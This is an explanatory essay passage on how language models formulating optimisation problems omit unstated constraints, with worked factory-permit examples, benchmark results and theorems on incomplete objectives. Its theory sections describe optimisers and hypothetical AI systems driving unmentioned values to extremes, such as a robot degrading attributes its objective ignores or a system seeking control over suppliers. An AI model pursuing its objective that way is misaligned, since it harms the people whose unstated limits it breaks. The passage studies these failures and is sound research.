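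The first test changed the wording of the tour problem but kept the distances the same. The easiest version described a delivery service looking for the shortest route, while the hardest asked for a "shortest Hamiltonian tour" through a set of nodes. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy stayed stable as the language became more difficult.

Next, they added a constant to the objective, for example by saying that the driver had to travel an extra 10 km whatever the route. This changes the total distance but not the best route, and it had almost no effect on accuracy.

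Finally, they added one or two constraints. In the backpack problem, the hiker had to take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and taking item 3 reduced the backpack's capacity by 2 kg. If *x*[*i*] is 1 when the hiker takes item *i* and 0 otherwise, *w*[*i*] is its weight and *C* is the original capacity, the additions are:

```
x[1] + x[2] = 1
w[1]x[1] + ... + w[n]x[n] ≤ C − 2x[3]
```

In the tour problem, one road was closed and the driver had to use exactly one of two others. In the stock problem, there was a maximum order on one day and a minimum stock level on another. These changes required no new variables and left the problems about as hard for a solver as before. Yet DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell substantially on all three problems, both when it wrote code for a solver and when it tried to work out the answer in text. Chen and colleagues report that the failures included constraints the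 model had omitted.

Models had much less trouble with the standard versions. When DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote solver code for the backpack problem, the plans satisfied every constraint at all three difficulty levels. For the tour problem, 98% of plans did so at the easiest level and 88% at the hardest.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models rely on patterns from familiar problems instead of reasoning fully about the constraints they are given. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the added constraints made the problems harder to translate. They gave the model more to write down, and a capacity that depends on item 3 is harder to express than a constant of 10 km. A fairer test of familiarity would compare unusual constraints with common ones that are equally hard to express. The accuracy figures also combine omitted constraints with constraints that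 the model included but got wrong.

Either way, DeepSeek-V3.2 mishandled some of the added constraints even though the prompt stated all of them in plain English. Like those constraints, a solvent permit is absent from the textbook version of a production problem, so a model might drop it even if the plant's owner mentioned it. Stating a limit makes it more likely to reach the solver but does not guarantee that it will.

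### Problems with complete descriptions

The main weakness of this evidence is that the benchmark descriptions are nearly complete. Li and colleagues kept a problem only if experts agreed that its description was materially unambiguous, and they accepted a reference formulation only if reviewers could trace it to the text. These rules make sense for a benchmark, since experts would otherwise disagree about the right answer, but they exclude constraints that a user expects and does not mention. The plant owner's request could meet these rules because its arithmetic is clear.

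The list of error types in OptArgus includes a group called "Missing Implicit Constraints", which covers rules that people in a field take for granted, such as legally required rest between shifts and the expectation that an airline crew will end up back at its base. These are close to common-sense limits, but the group also includes structural constraints, such as the rule that a vehicle on tracks can't leave them. The experts used only the four broad categories for real model outputs, so there is no separate figure for this group.

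The problems may have offered few opportunities to make such mistakes, since a model can't omit a rule about crew rest, for example, from a problem that has no crews. In another part of the study, Li and colleagues tried to plant each of their 83 error types in correct solutions to the same 484 problems. For 25 types, including 13 of the 31 that concern constraints, they found no problem where the error could be planted cleanly.

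Zhou and colleagues suggest that constraints are the largest source of error because they carry the implicit requirements of a description. Their three benchmarks contain implicit requirements, but their error breakdown does not separate these from explicit ones. The only implicit requirement they discuss in detail, the option to meet demand late, is structural. In OPT-Engine, the text states every added constraint. Refai and Ahmed compare models with the textbook formulations of textbook problems.

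None of these four studies reports how often a model leaves out a constraint that the user expected but did not state, such as a budget, a law, a safety margin or the ability to undo a decision. A study could measure this with the same definition of recall but a different reference formulation. Researchers would have to collect requests from people with real decisions to make, find out separately which plans those people would refuse to carry out, and write the reference from both. For example, the plant's owner would reject an illegal plan, so the permit would be in the reference even though it was not in the request.

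Such a study is especially needed for the strongest models, because existing benchmarks are becoming less informative about them. Li and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro out of their comparison because the 484 problems were relatively easy for these models and would have produced too few errors to study. They expect both models to fail on harder problems. Chen and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.1, conclude that even frontier models struggle when constraints differ from the standard version of a problem. Still, errors in reading a clear description should become rarer as models improve.

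Reading the request more carefully does not help a model with the permit, because the owner never mentions it. If models' reading improves faster than their ability to notice what a request leaves out, unstated limits will cause a growing share of the remaining errors, even if the total number of errors falls.

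## Do language models add limits that nobody stated?

Language models supply some of the requirements that a user leaves out. They are good at supplying conventions that apply to almost every request, but much worse at supplying rules that matter only in certain circumstances, such as most permit requirements. The best evidence comes from chatbots, phone assistants and textbook planning problems, because researchers have mostly tested optimisation systems on limits that are structural or already stated in the text.

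A model can add the solvent permit to the plant's formulation only if it has learned that factories often need emissions permits, retrieves that fact while working on a request about costs and quantities, and turns it into an inequality. A model could answer every direct question about permits correctly and still leave the permit constraint out of a formulation.

### Knowledge that stays out of the formulation

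Gurobi's *Write problems as unambiguous as possible* gives the example of a user who wants to run five applications on Amazon's cloud as cheaply as possible, using the EC2 service, the Fargate service or both. In the short version of the request, the user says only that each application has its own processor and memory requirements. In the longer version, the user adds that a Fargate instance runs one application, while an EC2 machine can run several if their combined requirements fit within its capacity.

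Let *x*[*i*,*k*] be 1 if application *i* runs on EC2 machine *k* and 0 otherwise. If *u*[*i*] and *m*[*i*] are the processor power and memory that the application needs, and *U*[*k*] and *M*[*k*] are what the machine has, the rule for EC2 is:

```
u[1]x[1,k] + ... + u[5]x[5,k] ≤ U[k]     processor
m[1]x[1,k] + ... + m[5]x[5,k] ≤ M[k]     memory
```

Suppose five applications each need two processor cores and each machine has four. If the formulation checks each application against a machine's capacity separately, each one fits, and the solver will put all five on a single machine even though they need three.

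According to Gurobi's *I don’t understand how hosting applications works*, language models very likely know how cloud hosting works but were "currently unlikely to convert this knowledge into correct constraints". Gurobi suspects that the models had almost never seen a similar problem and so had no formulation to adapt. That fits what Chen and colleagues later found when they added unusual constraints to textbook problems. But Gurobi gives no failure rate and assumes, without testing, that the models knew how cloud hosting works.

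The case is also out of date, because a later note in Gurobi's *Tips and pitfalls* reports that OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could solve practically all of the guide's problem cases. The missing rule was structural, since applications that share a machine have to stay within its capacity. The example shows that a model can leave out a constraint it probably has the knowledge to include, and that longer reasoning can fix this when the constraint is structural.

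Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested whether models knew the relevant facts when they answered wrongly. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists except for one decisive fact, and asked models to choose between the two names. They also asked about that fact separately for each scientist. With little time to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of cases, and in 61% of those errors it had answered both separate questions correctly. With more reasoning, its error rate fell to 6.2%. For every model they tested, errors where it got both separate questions wrong made up 5.5% or less of the total.

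Their second test, which is closer to daily life, has 500 questions with two possible answers each, one of which is tempting but breaks a practical constraint. In one question, a tester is waiting at an inspection pad to pull a trailer's breakaway switch and check its brake battery, and the model must choose whether the owner should tow the trailer there or walk over without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 18 questions wrong (3.6%), GPT-5.2 got 44, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 81 and DeepSeek V3.2 got 182 (36.4%).

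These figures don't show how often models miss unstated limits. As Hu and colleagues point out, the prompt contains the decisive constraint, so the model has to apply it rather than supply it. The researchers also built the questions around tempting wrong answers, which ordinary requests may not have. The ranking also warrants some caution because a GPT model wrote the scenarios and Claude helped filter and alter them.

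Another of their examples does leave the limit out. A person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because 50 metres is a short distance. The person doesn't say that the car has to be at the car wash, presumably because nobody would think to. If a model formulated the question as minimising effort and left this requirement out, the solver's answer would also be to walk.

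### Looking for constraints between pairs of variables

A system can also prompt the model to look for unstated constraints. Hao and colleagues' planning system, LLMFP, has a step called the Definer, which lists the goal, decision variables and constraints before the model writes any code. Its prompt includes an instruction to consider how each pair of decision variables might be related, including through an "underlying assumption" or "unmentioned commonsense". The model has to write out its reasoning before listing the constraints.

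In the coffee company's problem, comparing the group of variables for beans received with the group for coffee roasted should lead the model to the constraint that a roastery can't roast more than it receives. Comparing roasting with shipping should lead it to the constraint that a roastery can't ship more than it roasts. Five such groups make ten pairs to compare, and the number grows quickly, since *n* groups make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

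When Hao and colleagues removed the Definer, LLMFP with GPT-4o found the best plan for 8.6% of coffee questions, down from 64.7%. Its average success rate over five kinds of problem fell from 79.1% to 63.7%, but its rate on a problem about robots visiting stations in a warehouse rose from 72% to 90%. The main failure on the warehouse problem was unrelated to missing limits: the generated code overwrote the distance function it had been given and set every distance to 1.

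The experiment removed the whole Definer, including the lists of goals and variables, so it can't show how much the instruction about pairs contributed. On average, accuracy fell further without the step that describes each variable in detail before coding (to 56.9%) or the step in which the model reviews its own work (to 57.2%).

Hao and colleagues report that even with the instruction, the Definer sometimes missed one of the two roastery rules. The solver then set the beans or the roasting to zero, producing a plan in which the company delivered coffee without buying or roasting any. Models also differ in how much help they need. The researchers adjusted their prompts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it naturally considered more constraints than GPT-4o did.

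At the plant there is only one pair of variables, the outputs of lines A and B. A model that considers what the two lines share might think of workers, electricity or a permit, so the method has some chance of finding this limit. The best it could write is:

```
r[A]a + r[B]b ≤ L        emissions within the permit
```

Somebody at the plant would still have to supply the emission rates *r*[*A*] and *r*[*B*] and the permitted amount *L*. Going through pairs of variables is even less likely to reveal a ban on running line A at night, because no pair involves the time of day. The method works best for structural constraints, which often connect quantities already in the problem. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that LLMFP needs a clear, detailed description and struggles when important information is missing.

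### How often models guess a requirement

Yang and colleagues measured how often models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They used three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each task they collected 20 plausible requirements. Some came from developers' published prompts, and GPT-4o generated the others from possible failures or flawed outputs. The researchers kept a requirement if at least one of three human annotators thought it important. Each test prompt stated ten of the 20, and they checked the outputs against all 20.

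In one study, a model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met it. This happened in 41.1% of cases. Of the three models, the reasoning model o3-mini did best, at 44.7%. Leaving a requirement out lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average and by as much as 93.1%.

The average covers large differences between types of requirement. Models guessed 70.7% of those about format, such as putting a summary at the beginning, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The format figure may overstate how much models infer, because a model that starts every long answer with a summary will meet that requirement without inferring anything about the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that such habits come from training.

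The solvent permit is a conditional requirement, because it matters only when a factory emits solvent and a plan would emit too much. The 22.9% figure is therefore a better guide to it than the 41.1% figure, although neither comes from a test of optimisation formulations.

Models' guesses about unstated requirements are also unstable. A model's success with an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as its success with a stated one. When a developer released a new version of a model, success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released in the same year, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt hadn't asked for it. If a company relies on a model to account for permits, an update could change whether it does so without anyone noticing.

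Models miss more requirements when a prompt states many of them, which limits how well stating every requirement works as a remedy. When a prompt stated a single requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 in the same prompt, average accuracy was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3, a smaller model. Some of the requirements conflicted, but models also missed ones with no obvious conflict, such as mentioning what transport was available. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that models have trouble following many instructions together, based on tests that include newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus.

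Yang and colleagues used a search procedure to choose which requirements to put in the prompt, leaving out many that the model already met by default. This improved accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. But they started with a full list of requirements and a test for each one. The plant's owner would have to remember the permit before it could go on such a list.

### Agents that have to find the limits themselves

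Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested requirements much closer to common-sense limits. Their subjects are agents, meaning language models that carry out a task by taking actions. The agents work on a simulated iPhone, with actions based on Apple's Shortcuts app, and receive short requests with something important left unsaid. There are 205 scenarios in four categories:

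- **Implicit reasoning (70 scenarios).** Someone at a medical appointment asks the agent to turn on Do Not Disturb, but emergency contacts may still need to get through.
- **Catastrophic risk (56).** A user wants to delete old documents to free up space, and expects to keep active projects and files that have no backup.
- **Privacy and security (46).** An email thread that the agent has to forward to a new vendor contains internal comments about pricing.
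- **Accessibility (33).** A user with impaired vision wants help setting up a video call, which calls for larger text and voice guidance.

The agent sees the request and descriptions of the apps and settings it can use, but not the scenario's hidden rules. It takes one action at a time, up to a default limit of 50, and another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, simulates the result. GPT-5.2 then checks the agent's actions and the final state of the phone against typically three to five criteria, such as checking the backup status before deleting any file. An agent passes only if it meets all of them.

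The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | All scenarios | Catastrophic risk | Privacy and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 48.3% | 48.2% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5 | 44.9% | 48.2% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.5% | 50.0% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.7% | 39.3% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 27.3% | 32.1% | 21.7% |
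| GPT-5.1 | 20.5% | 30.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 4.9% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected the scenarios for difficulty, so their results don't show that the best agents miss unstated requirements in half of all ordinary requests. A language model drafted each scenario, and a leading model attempted it. If the attempt succeeded, the first model made the scenario harder, for example by adding a timing constraint. This continued until the attempt failed or the process reached its maximum number of rounds. After human review, a scenario stayed in the set only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less on it and at least one met every criterion.

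Such a filter can make scores much lower than success rates in ordinary use. Suppose two models each handle 950 of 1,000 ordinary requests correctly, and they fail on different ones. The filter removes the 900 requests that both models handle correctly and keeps the other 100. Each model passes half of those, so it scores 50%, although it handles 95% of ordinary requests correctly.

The filter could affect the ranking too. It kept only scenarios that at least one of the models used for filtering had failed, which lowers those models' scores compared with the rest. GPT-5.2-pro isn't among the five filtering models that Sirdeshmukh and Wetter name, which may have helped it come first. In any case, its lead over GPT-5 is smaller than the margin of error.

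An agent can also fail a scenario without crossing a limit. In one accessibility scenario, the user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so that two people can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent has to connect the AirPods, switch the sound to mono, centre the balance and make sure the podcast is still playing. Switching to mono pauses playback, so an agent that doesn't press play again fails the whole scenario. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the criteria in a scenario, far more than its pass rate might suggest.

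During the selection, two experts checked that each hidden requirement was one that people generally share and that the agent could discover, so the failures aren't simply the result of trick questions. About half of the scenarios concern catastrophic risk or privacy, and their hidden requirements resemble the unstated limits of everyday requests. The request to delete old documents is almost the same as the earlier example of freeing up space on a laptop. None of the four categories covers budgets.

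Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also examined 156 attempts in which the agent met some of the criteria and could have found the information it needed for the rest. Agents often acted without first checking places such as the user's calendar or accessibility settings. They also switched on a main feature without the settings it depended on, or changed something without checking whether the change should be temporary.

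*AURA* (2026) also suggests that looking up facts about the situation matters a great deal. It describes an agent that can check facts about the people in a scene, such as whether someone is available. On 100 requests with an unspoken need, an agent that took the request literally scored 0.223 out of 1 for addressing that need, while one that alternated between reasoning and looking things up scored 0.733. Adding a step to infer the user's intention raised the score only to 0.804. The model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and old, so the differences between the scores are more informative than the scores.

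Even without the filter, the 48.3% can't be used to estimate how often a model would include an unstated limit in a formulation, because writing a formulation is harder than the agents' task in some ways and easier in others. The phone agent can check whether a file has a backup before deleting it, but a model that has only the plant owner's sentence can't look up the permit. However, if the model thinks of the backup rule and has a record of which files have copies, it can write the rule once and the solver will apply it to every file, whereas an agent has to remember the rule each time it deletes something.

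Better models may not fix the problem as quickly as o1 fixed Gurobi's hosting example. In *Implicit Intelligence*, GPT-5.1 and the standard version of GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-5. Extra reasoning raised the pass rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 by only about 1.5 percentage points and didn't help the other models. None of these studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026, and the newest models may well account for a permit more often.

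## Why does the optimiser end up where the missing constraint would have stopped it?

An optimiser breaks a missing limit whenever that improves its score. If respecting a limit lowers the best achievable score, some plan that breaks it scores higher, and leaving the limit out of the formulation makes that plan available. Leaving out a limit that doesn't lower the best score usually does no harm. The plant from the first section shows both cases.

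### The plant with and without its permit

The plant has to make 1,000 units a day, so line B makes whatever line A does not, and *b* = 1,000 − *a*. Putting this into the cost and the emissions leaves a single variable:

```
cost    = 4a + 7(1,000 − a)    = 7,000 − 3a    dollars
solvent = 2a + 0.5(1,000 − a)  = 500 + 1.5a    kg
```

Moving a unit from line B to line A saves $3 and adds 1.5 kg of solvent emissions. If the problem omits the permit limit, the solver can keep moving units until line B makes nothing. The plan then costs $4,000 and emits 2,000 kg. With the limit included, emissions of 500 + 1.5*a* kg, where *a* is the number of units made on line A, can't exceed 1,250 kg, so line A can make at most 500 units. The cheapest legal plan is to make 500 units on each line, which costs $5,500 and emits exactly 1,250 kg.

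The permit is a binding constraint here, because the best legal plan meets it exactly. Its shadow price, the amount that one more kilogram would save, is $2, because an extra kilogram would let the plant move two-thirds of a unit to line A (1 ÷ 1.5). The illegal plan exceeds the permit by 750 kg, so breaking the permit accounts for the entire $1,500 (750 × $2) that the plan appears to save.

Some course notes, such as *What if analysis?* (2025), define the shadow price as the increase in the objective, which would make it −$2 here because extra solvent lowers the cost. A shadow price holds only over a range. At the plant, it is $2 for any permit between 500 and 2,000 kg. Below 500 kg no plan is legal, and above 2,000 kg a looser permit saves nothing because line A already makes everything.

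With a smaller order, the missing permit makes no difference:

| Units to make | Permit in the formulation? | Line A | Line B | Cost | Solvent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | No | 600 | 0 | $2,400 | 1,200 kg |
| 600 | Yes | 600 | 0 | $2,400 | 1,200 kg |
| 1,000 | No | 1,000 | 0 | $4,000 | 2,000 kg |
| 1,000 | Yes | 500 | 500 | $5,500 | 1,250 kg |

The permit starts to bind at 625 units. A company could use the shorter formulation for months of small orders and get a legal plan every day. The first order for 700 units would then put the company 150 kg over the limit.

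This also makes forgotten limits more dangerous than they look. People may forget a limit because their usual plans stay within it, but it may be the first one an optimiser reaches. The plant's usual split, 400 units on line A and 600 on line B, is legal but costs $5,800, so the solver drops it for a plan that costs $1,800 less. Even with the correct formulation, the solver uses up the 150 kg that the usual split leaves spare, because doing so saves $300. If the owner was relying on those 150 kg as a safety margin, the formulation needs a constraint for that too.

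### Corners

The plant's formulation is a linear program, so its objective and constraints contain no squares, products of variables or other nonlinear terms. If a linear program has a best solution and its feasible region has corners, at least one corner is a best solution.

Suppose the region is a flat shape with straight sides, and the starting plan is somewhere in the middle. A linear objective changes at a constant rate in any given direction, so if moving in some direction improves the score, the score keeps improving until the plan reaches a constraint. The plan is then on an edge. The score also changes at a constant rate along the edge, so following the edge in the better direction, or in either direction if the score stays the same, leads to a corner.

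There is also a short proof for regions that don't extend forever. Every plan in such a region is a weighted average of the corners, and its cost is the same weighted average of the corners' costs. An average can't be lower than the lowest number in it, so no plan can cost less than the cheapest corner.

At the plant, the requirement to make 1,000 units reduces the feasible region to a line segment. At one end, line B makes everything for $7,000, and at the other, line A makes everything for $4,000. The 500–500 plan is the midpoint and costs $5,500. The permit removes the cheaper half of the segment, so the midpoint becomes an endpoint and the solver stops there. Without the permit, the solver continues to the $4,000 plan and stops only because line B can't make fewer than zero units.

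The size of the breach therefore depends on the next constraint the solver reaches. If line A could make only 800 units, the solver would stop there, with 1,700 kg of solvent and a cost of $4,600. Nothing in the formulation would make it stop sooner as the breach became more serious.

A more general argument applies even without corners or straight lines. Suppose deleting a constraint lets an optimiser find a plan with a strictly better score. That plan must break the deleted constraint, because otherwise it would have been allowed before, and the earlier optimum would have scored at least as well. This holds for any objective and any optimiser that finds the optimum.

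Ties are the one complication. If both lines cost $4 a unit, every split would cost $4,000, with or without the permit. The solver could return any of them, so the user would get a legal plan only by luck.

### Optimisers don't always go to extremes

Optimisers nearly always push things to extremes in linear programs, but they don't always do so in other problems. Suppose that line A becomes more expensive to run as its output rises, because of overtime and wear, so that making *a* units costs 4*a* + 0.005*a*² dollars. The next unit on line A then costs about 4 + 0.01*a* dollars, which reaches line B's $7 when *a* is 300. The cheapest plan is to make 300 units on line A and 700 on line B. This plan emits 950 kg, so the missing permit makes no difference.

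If the cost rises more slowly, at 4*a* + 0.002*a*², the cheapest plan makes 750 units on line A and 250 on line B. Neither line is at an extreme, but the plan emits 1,625 kg, which is illegal, and saves only $125 over the best legal plan. An optimiser can therefore cross a missing limit without going to an extreme, and it will do so even for a very small gain.

Whole numbers and yes/no choices cause a different problem, because removing a constraint can change the best score even when the best plan doesn't reach the constraint's limit. This can't happen in a linear program. Suppose the children's party has time for one activity and a budget of $100. Pony rides cost $120, a magician costs $90, and the children would enjoy the pony rides more. The best party within the budget has the magician and leaves $10 unspent. One more dollar wouldn't change the plan, so the budget's shadow price is zero,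 but without the budget constraint the solver would book the pony rides.

### Dantzig's diet

George Dantzig, who invented the simplex method for solving linear programs, describes in *The Diet Problem* (1990) how he came across missing limits when he tried to plan his own meals.

The method had already been tested on diets in 1947, when nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 working days finding the cheapest adequate one, a problem with nine equations in 77 unknowns. The diet cost $39.69 a year, 24 cents less than the one the economist George Stigler had found with a clever rule of thumb. The method returns a corner solution, which here means a diet of at most nine foods, so the diet will be monotonous unless somebody adds a constraint that requires variety.

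In the early 1950s, Dantzig's doctor told him to lose weight. Dantzig decided to let a computer choose his food from over 500 items, with fewer than 1,500 calories a day. To avoid hunger, he maximised fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of its water.

Dantzig's model first produced a slightly odd but conceivable diet, plus 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid containing no water, so the model counted all of its weight as filling. The error was in the data, but a cap on vinegar would have limited its effect. Dantzig decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it.

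The next day's diet included 200 bouillon cubes, and this time the cause was an unstated constraint. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements had no limit on salt. The doctor replied that none was necessary, because "most people had enough sense not to consume too much". The requirements left out what any reader would take for granted, much as Grice's maxim of quantity would suggest. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, and he says this is how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

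After that, the computer's solution included two pounds of bran a day. Dantzig capped the bran, and the next solution had two pounds of blackstrap molasses instead, which apparently had similar nutrients. Each new limit moved the solution to another food that nobody had thought to restrict. His wife, Anne, then put him on a diet she had based partly on the computer's menus, and he lost 22 pounds.

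The amounts differ between retellings. One linear programming textbook mentions several litres of vinegar, while Dantzig's 500 gallons would be about 1,900 litres. The textbook also hints that the story may not be true. Dantzig was writing almost forty years later, so his figures may not be exact either. The mechanism doesn't depend on the exact figures, since any food that scores well per calorie and has no cap would lead to the same result.

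Modellers also leave constraints out on purpose. Jensen and Bard note in *Sensitivity Analysis* that it can be convenient to omit some at first to keep a problem manageable, and that a solver can efficiently update its answer when a new one is added. This works if the modeller knows which constraints to add back, but Dantzig had to discover his missing constraints from the menus his model produced.

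### Variables that the objective ignores

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a more general claim in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a comment on Edge.org. He wrote that a system optimising *n* variables, with an objective that depends on only *k* of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. Russell compares this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

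Optimisers often, but not always, push variables missing from the objective to extreme values. The colour of the plant's boxes is missing from the objective, but changing it saves nothing, so minimising cost doesn't favour any colour. Solvent emissions are also missing, but they are tied to cost, and every $2 saved puts another kilogram of solvent into the air. The solver therefore pushes emissions to 2,000 kg, the most that a plan for 1,000 units can produce without waste. If line A had been the cleaner line as well as the cheaper one, the same solver would have pushed emissions to their minimum, and the owner would never have noticed that the permit was missing.

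A modest target removes the incentive to break the permit but doesn't forbid breaking it. One objection to Russell's claim is that it seems to need an ambitious goal, because maximising something without limit may require very unusual conditions, while a system could meet an ordinary target in an ordinary way. If the owner asked only for a plan that costs no more than $5,800, the usual split would do. But so would any plan with at least 400 units on line A, and five-sixths of those plans are illegal.

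A moderate target can also turn into an extreme one when the world is uncertain. Suppose that the plant's output *q* varies because machines break down, and the owner asks a system to keep it as close as possible to 1,000 units. If the system minimises the average squared miss, its objective has two parts:

```
E[(q − 1,000)²] = Var(q) + (E[q] − 1,000)²
```

Once the average output is right, the second part is zero, and the only way to improve the score is to reduce the variance. The system could keep spare lines running, stockpile materials or try to control its suppliers. Each step makes the output a little steadier, so a powerful enough optimiser would always have more to do, and would pursue reliability to an extreme even though the output target was ordinary. A formulation as small as the plant's doesn't allow any of this, because it has no variables for stockpiles or suppliers. The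 objection is therefore quite convincing for narrow problems and less so for systems that can act in many ways.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of Russell's claim. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, but the objective that the person gives to a robot mentions only *J* of them:

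```
s = (s[1], ..., s[L])    the state of the world
C(s) ≤ 0                 limited resources
s[i] ≥ b[i]              the lowest possible value of attribute i
U(s)                     what the person values, based on all L attributes
V(s)                     what the robot maximises, based on J < L attributes
```

More of any attribute is better for the person, and more of any mentioned attribute raises the robot's score. Each attribute also uses resources, so *C* rises with each one. All three functions are continuous. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within its resources and eventually gets as close as possible to the highest score.

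The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the score. It could then spend those resources on a mentioned attribute and raise the score, so the original state would not have been the best one.

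The plant fits this model if the attributes are *m*, the money saved compared with making everything on line B, and *c*, the cleanness of the air, measured as minus the kilograms of solvent. The equations for cost and solvent then give this resource limit:

```
m + 2c + 1,000 ≤ 0
```

The objective contains only *m*. The result implies that *c* falls to its minimum of −2,000, as the solver found. The 2 in front of *c* is the shadow price.

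The proof's main assumption is that all attributes compete for the same resources. This guarantees a trade-off between the attributes in the objective and those left out, which the proof needs. The assumption is reasonable for money and clean air at this plant, but it wouldn't be if line A were both cheaper and cleaner.

The first result doesn't show that the person ends up worse off, since an attribute at its minimum may not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem addresses this. Its condition is that, for any level of value *u*, the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and are worth at least *u* to the person is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either violates the constraint or makes the world undesirable. The condition holds if and only if, for every incomplete objective and every *u*, however low, the robot eventually brings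 the person's value down to *u* or below, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough.

The proof uses the same trade. Compactness ensures that, among the states worth at least *u*, one has the highest robot score. From that state, the robot can score higher by giving up some of an unmentioned attribute in exchange for a mentioned one. Since no state worth at least *u* has a higher score, the new state must be worth less than *u*.

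Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and nothing can fall below zero, the optimum has about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, total value rose at first and then fell, and the designers eventually ended up worse off whichever two attributes the objective included.

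### How much the theorem proves

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique of the theorem, Neth (2026) argues that the theorem leaves out too much and requires too much. According to the theorem, things would go badly if an unmentioned attribute could fall far enough, but perhaps it can't. Neth's example has two attributes, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*), with a total value of *x* + *y*. Neither can fall below zero, and 2^*x* + 2^*y* can't exceed 20. Maximising happiness alone leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a world that started with 3 units of each, but a small gain for one that started with 2.

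The compactness condition also excludes anyone for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. This seems wrong, because a bad objective can do harm even if the harm is finite.

Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Together with the first result, the condition implies that optimisation eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start. It holds at the plant when the order is for 1,000 units, because today's plan is legal and every plan with the air at its dirtiest is illegal. It fails when the order is for 600 units, because the dirtiest efficient plan is then both legal and the cheapest.

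Actual Balance fits permits better than the main theorem does. The theorem assumes that the person's value rises smoothly with each attribute, but the owner hardly cares whether the plant emits 1,200 kg or 1,250 kg and cares a great deal if it emits 1,251 kg. Neth points out that the first result makes no such assumption about what the person values, and requires only that the robot's score rise with each attribute included in the objective.

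Neth also stresses that these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm arrives. This limitation is important for a policy that a government pursues for years, because somebody may notice the damage and stop. It matters less for a solver, which goes straight to the final state and returns the plan within seconds. A later section covers the remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, such as changing the objective along the way.

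### When the objective does mention the solvent

Suppose that the language model remembers solvent but adds it to the objective as a charge of *p* dollars per kilogram, instead of writing a constraint. The total becomes:

```
4a + 7b + p(2a + 0.5b) = 7,000 + 500p − (3 − 1.5p)a
```

If the charge *p* is below $2, the solver still puts everything on line A, which emits 2,000 kg. If *p* is above $2, it puts everything on line B, which is legal but costs $7,000 to run. At exactly $2, every split scores the same. No value of *p* makes the 500–500 plan the only best answer, because a linear program's only best answer is always at a corner of the feasible region, and that plan is a corner only when the permit is a constraint.

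*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves a general result about objectives that include everything a person cares about but weigh it differently. If the person would hate one of the states in which no attribute can improve without another getting worse, then some objective that values all the right attributes leads to that state. In the paper's example, a restaurant's AI system has an objective that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves only that such objectives exist and notes that they may not be likely. At the plant, though, they are easy to find, since any charge below $2 gives one.

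El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that a flawed measure can turn from useless to harmful as optimisation continues, depending on the gap between the measure and the true goal, and in particular on how common very large gaps are. When they are common enough, the option with the best measured score is increasingly likely to have a huge error. This analysis assumes that the goal and the gap are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* and find that dependence between the two does not change the kind of effect when extreme values of both are rare.

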